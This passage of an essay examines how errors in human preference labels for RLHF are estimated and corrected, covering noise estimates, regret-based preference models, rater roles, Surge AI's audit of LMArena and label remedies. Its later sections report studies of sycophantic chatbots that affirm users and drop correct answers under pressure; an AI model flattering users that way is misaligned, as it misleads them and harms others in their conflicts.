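The paper's theorems don't remove this difficulty, because each assumes that one of the two unknowns in the equation is already known. One theorem shows that training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are right, and another shows that it recovers the flip rates if the preferences are right.

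### Where an error rate of 48% comes from

Published estimates of noise can look like measurements of how often raters go wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these figures for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
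| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |

The estimated 39% noise rate in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, is the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab. This program looks for labels that conflict with a machine-learning model's confident predictions. Because it uses those predictions as the standard of correctness, it may flag labels from a rater who has unusual tastes but reads every word. It may also miss a mistake that nearly everyone makes, because the model will learn to predict it.

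The format of the data may explain much of the difference between datasets. Pan and colleagues train models that judge one response at a time, while Anthropic's raters compared two. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, so they seem to have split each comparison into two samples, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

Suppose Carla compares two bad answers and correctly picks the better one. After the split, the bad answer she chose has a positive label. A model that sees this answer alone will probably expect a negative label, so Cleanlab may flag it even though Carla made no mistake. HelpSteer largely avoids this problem because its labels are ratings of individual responses, so its lower figure doesn't show that its raters were ten times as careful as Anthropic's.

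Pan and colleagues use the estimates to decide how much data to exclude. Their method tends to drop the labels that differ most from what the model predicts for similar responses. On SHP, that rule would exclude nearly half the data.

The method was tested on the three datasets with the lowest estimates. Each dataset's ratings were turned into positive and negative labels, which were treated as the truth, and some of them were then flipped. This is a reasonable way to test recovery from known flips, but it can't show whether the original labels were right, because it assumes that they were.

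### The robot hand and the brick wall

In robotics, researchers sometimes have a more definite standard, because a programmer has written a formula that rewards the robot for doing its task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared such a formula with people's preferences between clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The formula contradicted 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in another. The researchers call this label noise and blame the quality of the human data.

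Carelessness alone doesn't explain a 60% disagreement rate very well. A rater who chooses at random will disagree with the reward about half the time, so carelessness should push the rate towards 50%, not past it. Unless there were very few labels or somebody reversed the scale, the raters were probably responding to something that the formula left out or scored differently.

The systems trained on these labels also did surprisingly well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 with the first set and 89.0 with the second, and a rival method scored 76.3 and 75.1. If most of the labels had been wrong, we would expect the hand to perform badly after training on them. In a separate test with a simulated four-legged robot, performance dropped as the share of deliberately flipped labels approached 50%.

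This is only partial evidence that the raters were right, because the systems also learned from recordings of the hand at work, and Yang and colleagues' method partly imitated those recordings. A system that copies competent movements may do well even if it learns very little from the labels.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives another reason sensible people might contradict a programmed reward. The usual approach puts the total reward from each clip into the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far the robot fell short of the best decisions it could have made.

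When actions have predictable results, the regret for a clip is

value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

The value of a situation is the total reward that the best possible decisions would collect from then on. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, it speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car is already about to crash, but it swerves and escapes with a scrape. With some invented numbers, the two clips might look like this:

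| | Speeds towards the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −10 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −10 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |

Suppose Ben marks the escape as better. If people judge clips by reward collected, his label is wrong, since −10 is less than 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a program that looks for improbable labels would flag it. If people judge clips by regret, his label is right, and the opposite label would be very surprising. Ben, the clips and the programmed reward are the same in both cases, so whether his label counts as a mistake depends on the theory of how people judge clips.

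*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, discusses two paths that both collect a reward of −2, although only one makes good progress. The paths are tied on reward, so a rater who consistently chooses the better one will seem to have a strong preference between equal options.

Some evidence supports regret. When Knox and colleagues collected human preferences between paths in a simple driving game, regret predicted those preferences better than collected reward did, and using it led to systems that behaved more as people wanted. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognize a good decision, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they judge the decision rather than a lucky outcome. A rater who prefers the clip in which somebody buys a winning lottery ticket may be judging the outcome.

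A similar difference could account for some of the labels about the robot hand. Suppose one clip shows the hand holding the pen steadily but slightly out of place, while another shows it rescuing a pen it has nearly dropped. The steady clip might collect more reward, but a person could still sensibly prefer the rescue. Comparing the same labels with regret instead of reward would show how many of the contradictions remain.

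Even then, how to interpret a disagreement between the labels and the programmed reward depends on what the reward is for. If the developer wants exactly what the formula measures, labels that contradict it are poor evidence of what the developer wants. But if the formula is only a programmer's attempt to describe good handling of a pen, a disagreement might show that the programmer got it wrong.

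### Training the raters to fit the formula

A developer can try to influence people to label according to a chosen formula, rather than look for one that fits how they already label. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a delivery game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A path that stops for a coin may collect more reward during a short clip, while one that heads straight for the destination has less regret.

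In one experiment, some participants saw the total reward for each path, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. The labels from each group that saw a number still fitted that number better than the control group's labels did.

In a more practical experiment, the researchers hid the numbers but taught people to work them out. Each group had ten people, who labeled 50 pairs. Again, their labels moved towards the formula they had learned, whether it used reward collected or regret. All the groups had learned the same points for moves, coins and deliveries, so the researchers had changed only how people applied those points.

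An engineer who assumed that people judge by regret would find fewer "errors" among raters trained to use regret than among other raters. That wouldn't show that the other raters had been careless, because they might have been applying another method perfectly.

A better fit to the formula doesn't guarantee a better result, either. Labels from people trained to use regret produced a near-optimal driver more often than the control group's labels did. But labels from people trained to use reward collected did comparatively poorly, even though they fitted their formula better than the control group's labels did.

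The training was also hard to transfer to a new task. When people trained on the delivery game then judged a spaceship game, the lesson about collected reward still had an effect, but the lesson about regret didn't. The researchers suspect that the participants were tired, since regret is harder to work out. Changing only the wording of the question sometimes helped, though the effect was significant only for some formulas and settings.

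Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this choice of formula matters less for most current chatbot training, where a rater judges a single response instead of a sequence of actions. It should matter more when people judge AI systems that carry out long tasks, because a promising step can look unproductive if the clip ends too soon.

Training raters this way also gives them a rule to follow, so choosing the path with more regret can be a mistake for them but not for an untrained rater.

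## Which standard should decide, and who may overrule the rater?

An engineer who notices that Ana marked a false answer as better may be right to change her label if Ana's job was to apply the company's rules. But if her job was to show the company what people like, changing the label discards the information she was asked to provide.

Coyne describes three roles raters can have, and complains that developers rarely say which one they intend. Suppose Carla has to mark which of two jokes about a politician is more offensive. In the first role, extension, she applies the designers' judgment to jokes they haven't had time to read. If they read the jokes later and disagree with her, her label is wrong, and Coyne thinks they have no reason not to overrule her.

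In the second role, providing evidence, Carla tells the designers something they don't know, such as whether a drug dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. The designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence just because they had expected something else.

In the third role, authority, Carla helps decide what the model should do. Her vote counts because of who she is, whether or not she is likely to be right. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A rater can have it as a member of a "mini-legislature", Coyne's term for a group that represents the population, and probably only if the company has agreed to let the group decide.

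What counts as an error, and who may correct it, follows from the role:

| Role | A label is wrong if | Who may correct it | Is low agreement a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | The designers | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | The facts are otherwise | Anyone with better evidence | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports the rater's view, or misjudges other people's | The rater, or someone who surveys the community | Depends on the question |
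| Authority | It misrecords the rater's vote, or goes beyond what the group may decide | The rater, or whoever enforces limits set in advance | Usually not |

Coyne advises developers not to use agreement as a check when they are studying a population's views. This is right if each rater reports her own view. If 60 people find a joke offensive and 40 don't, the split is what the developer wanted to know. But Coyne also mentions raters who are good at detecting what other people think. If one of them says most people would be offended and another says most wouldn't, one of them is wrong, so low agreement among these raters is a sign of error.

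If raters have the authority to decide, a 55 to 45 split is no more of a problem than a close vote in a parliament. The split might still mean that they understood the question differently. Coyne suspects this is common in RLHF, because a request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses leaves raters unsure whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own.

Even an authority's decision can be recorded wrongly. US federal courts don't let jurors testify about how they reached their verdict. But as the court notes in *United States v. Michael Morris*, a juror may testify that somebody entered the verdict wrongly on the form. A judge who corrects the form is carrying out the jury's decision. *Rule 606* also lets jurors report improper outside influence, since a verdict that somebody else has steered isn't really theirs.

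### Screening a panel of a hundred

Coyne argues that raters can't both exercise authority and extend the designers' judgment, because their authority depends on their independence. Designers undermine that independence if they choose raters who agree with them, train raters on worked examples, or override raters who disagree.

Suppose a company picks 100 people by lot to decide whether its model should tell jokes about a politician's illness. Sixty oppose the jokes and 40 support them. The designers also support them. Before the vote, the designers give the panel practice cases and dismiss anyone whose answers differ too much from their own. Thirty of the opponents and 36 of the supporters pass, so the remaining panel votes 36 to 30 for the jokes.

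Everyone on the panel voted honestly and nobody overrode them, but the screening still reversed the result. Coyne is therefore right that the company can't truthfully say the public decided.

Worked examples are harder to classify. The designers can explain that the question covers real politicians but not fictional ones and still leave all 100 people free to vote as they like, but if they show a similar joke marked "acceptable", they are telling the panel how to vote. Coyne accepts that designers may choose the values and the voting method as long as they don't interfere afterwards. So the two roles conflict when designers and raters both try to settle the same question, but a company can combine them by giving each group a different question.

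According to Coyne, extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different targets. They can agree when the designers want to track something outside their own opinions. A company that wants its model to give correct drug doses, for example, should choose raters who know about drugs. If it keeps only raters who agree with its researchers, as OpenAI roughly did for InstructGPT, it may reject a pharmacist who correctly disagrees with them.

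Since one response can raise several of these questions, Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each. People with the relevant knowledge would judge facts, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. The company could decide on tone itself, because it owns the model and its reputation is at stake. A representative panel would handle political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

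In that last example, a panel could have authority over whether the model answers, but not over who won the election. If the panel's members favor a response that names the wrong winner, they are mistaken about the election however large their majority. Under Coyne's proposal, developers must also work out how to combine the separate labels when, say, the more accurate response is the more offensive one. Coyne replies that designers, evidence or a representative panel could settle this too. That is true, but developers would still need a way to choose among the three.

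### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI's attack on LMArena confuses some of these roles. The company reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but it reports this under the heading "52% Wrong", which is a much stronger claim than disagreement.

Surge AI doesn't say who checked the votes or what standard they used. Its two examples suggest that they checked facts. One is the vote about the cake pans. In the other, a voter preferred a response that said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, though she actually says it when she arrives in Oz. But many prompts don't have a factual answer, and Surge AI doesn't say how many of the roughly 260 disputed votes were for a false response. In the rest, the auditors may have just liked the other response more.

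Even the size of the disagreement is hard to interpret. If the auditors chose only between A and B, they disagreed with the voters about as often as random choices would. If they also used Arena's buttons for ties and for two bad answers, some of the disagreements may be between "A is better" and "tie". The post also doesn't report how often two auditors disagreed with each other.

In Coyne's terms, Surge AI treats the voters as witnesses to the facts. It complains that Arena doesn't remove people who repeatedly fail to spot fabrications, which would be reasonable if the voters were fact-checkers, but Arena mostly asks them what they prefer. If voters like long answers with emojis, that biases their votes as a measure of accuracy, but a measure of taste should include it. So Surge AI can fairly criticize people who use the leaderboard to choose a reliable medical assistant, but it has much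 less reason to criticize the voters.

Surge AI sells expert labelling, so it gains if developers distrust volunteers. In 2025 it was seeking a valuation above $15 billion, according to Reuters' *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion* (2025). This interest is a good reason to want to see the audit's method, though it doesn't make the audit wrong. A more useful audit would list separately the votes that favored a false claim, those that broke Arena's instructions, and those that the auditors merely disliked.

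### Comfort and agreement

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her sister forgot her birthday. Two possible responses both say that this must have hurt. The first adds that her sister is selfish, while the second asks whether her sister has had a difficult week. Both comfort Ana, but only the first agrees with her about her sister.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked whether ordinary people notice this difference. They took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the answers for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (mainly agreeing with the writer about what happened or who was to blame). The table shows the change from the answers without special instructions,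 in standard deviations:

| Answer written as | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Two clinically trained people then scored 60 of the answers, and 94 American adults without such training each read one post and its three answers. Both experts found an endorsing behavior in 30 instances, but a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 of them. The lay raters also found the three styles about equally helpful, rating them 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

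The experts scored what each answer did, not which answer was better, so their scores can correct a lay rater's description of an answer but can't overrule her preference. They show that Carla is wrong if she says the first response doesn't take Ana's side, but not if she says it is helpful. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing can be appropriate, for example when somebody really has treated the writer unfairly.

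The experts weren't very reliable about endorsing either, with a kappa of only 0.40 for their agreement on it, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Their judgments serve here as evidence about facts, so low agreement is a reason for caution, although both experts agreed on the 30 instances. The lay raters were also judging answers given to strangers, and nobody measured how any answer affected the person who received it.

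### The sister who didn't vote

One argument for overruling raters is that their choices have consequences for other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI model, which affirmed what they had done, or a model that didn't. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher. They also considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

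These are intentions, and willingness fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Still, the other people in those conflicts had an interest in the outcome but no say in the ratings. John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may hold people accountable for actions that harm the interests of others, though he adds that such harm doesn't always justify interfering.

Concern for Ana's sister therefore gives a developer a reason to train its model against Ana's preference, but not to record that Ana preferred something else. If Ana liked the response that called her sister selfish, her label is accurate, even though the developer has decided not to satisfy that preference.

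A second argument for overruling raters is that some don't know enough. If Ben marks an answer recommending a dangerous dose of paracetamol as the better medical advice, it would be reckless to train a model on his label out of respect for him. But this argument supports letting someone who knows about paracetamol overrule him, and Coyne points out that designers generally know no more about doses than their raters do.

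One objection to overruling people is that it is paternalistic. Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passerby may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passerby should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child or isn't in a state to think. A developer usually has time to warn a rater. They can show Ben the safe dose, or point out to Carla that a response takes Ana's side, and then ask again.

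Mill's argument doesn't fully protect a training label, though, because Ben's label helps shape the answers other people get, whereas the man on the bridge risks his own life. Dropping the label from the training data also doesn't stop Ben from reading whatever he likes. Paternalism is a stronger objection when a developer takes a style of response away from the users who prefer it.

It isn't clear that those users would gain much. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions. On a test that repeatedly pressed it to change its answers, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy above agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated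 the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the researchers detected no difference in how good the finished emails were or how often people changed their opinions.

A developer could conclude that imposing the accurate version would annoy people without helping them. But handling a complaint about the wrong headphones depends little on whether an assistant resists a false claim. The same result for medical questions would be far more surprising.

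People may also have sensible reasons for liking an agreeable assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they don't seem to have mistaken agreement for usefulness. A developer that followed the majority would give the other 45.4% an assistant they hadn't chosen.

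Coyne also warns that a company may present its own preferences as the public's. If the company with the panel announces that 66 ordinary citizens approved its jokes, and the jokes then cause an outcry, it can blame the citizens, although its own screening decided the vote. Coyne compares this to what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call "agency laundering". A company that openly says it overruled its raters because it thinks the jokes are fine may still be wrong about them, but it is clearly responsible for the decision.

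### Disagreement as an end in itself

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further in defending raters who disagree. They describe how language researchers first discarded disagreement as noise and later kept it because it could improve their models. They argue that developers should now preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it reflects the variety of human values.

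In one of their examples, a user asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response starts with the first recipe, while the other opens with a cheerful introduction. Two raters chose differently, and a developer who stores only the majority's choice has no record that some people like introductions. They cite research on two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to error.

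They want developers to publish every rater's label and information about who the raters are. They also suggest that a developer who can make only one decision copy courts, which issue a single ruling but also record dissenting judges' opinions.

Xu, Santosh and Plank call human label variation a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, but they still count misclicks and misread instructions as errors. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* likewise argues against keeping every label, because even the most subjective task produces some labels that come from fatigue or confusion. Variation is worth preserving when raters really disagree, but labels can also vary without reflecting anyone's values, as they would if every rater tossed a coin.

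Trying too hard to remove variation is also risky. The same paper describes how UCLA researchers sorted television programs by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. They succeeded, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would have grouped with it.

It can be very hard to tell dissent from error. Xu, Santosh and Plank describe 100 people who read that technological advances generally come in waves and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics do too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 said the text leaves it open, and one said the text contradicts it. The 17 have a good case, because electronics might be an exception to what "generally" happens. The last person may have misclicked or had an argument that nobody else thought of. Xu, Santosh and Plank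 concede that researchers can't yet separate dissent from error reliably, and that even written reasons help only somewhat. So it is safer to keep the odd label and mark it as doubtful than to delete it.

### Matching the remedy to the error

A developer who does know what went wrong can choose a remedy that fits:

| What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The rater pressed the wrong button | Restore the label she intended |
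| She had no preference | Ask again with a "no preference" option, or record that she had none |
| She believed something false about a response | Tell her the fact and ask again |
| She broke a clear rule | Relabel the pair under the rule |
| The rule was vague or bad | Change the rule, then relabel |
| She just disagrees with the reviewer | Leave the label alone |

Anyone who understands a clear rule can relabel a pair under it, but only Ana can say which button she meant to press or whether the facts would change her choice. If she was an anonymous visitor, the developer can't ask her. It can still record accuracy separately, as Arena does with its factuality score.

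The developer should store the guideline version with each label so that a reviewer can tell which rules an old label followed if the rules later change.

Applying the wrong remedy to even one label can destroy information. Suppose ten people vote on the two answers about cake pans, and six favor the false one. Ben, one of the six, knew that the pans differ but liked the false answer's crisp tone. An engineer assumes that he slipped and reverses his vote. The tally becomes five to five, and the file wrongly records that Ben preferred the correct answer.

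If the company later wants to know how often a confident tone beats accuracy, it will look for votes in which a false answer won, and it won't find Ben's. Deleting his vote would have lost the same information but left a gap instead of a false record. Showing Ben the measurements and asking him again would have kept his original vote.

Informing the rater can also be the wrong remedy. Suppose the vote was Ana's, and she preferred the correct answer but misclicked. She only needs a way to undo the click, but a researcher who assumes that the false answer fooled her shows her the measurements and asks again. She picks the correct answer this time, so the label is now right, but the researcher will wrongly report that the facts changed her mind.
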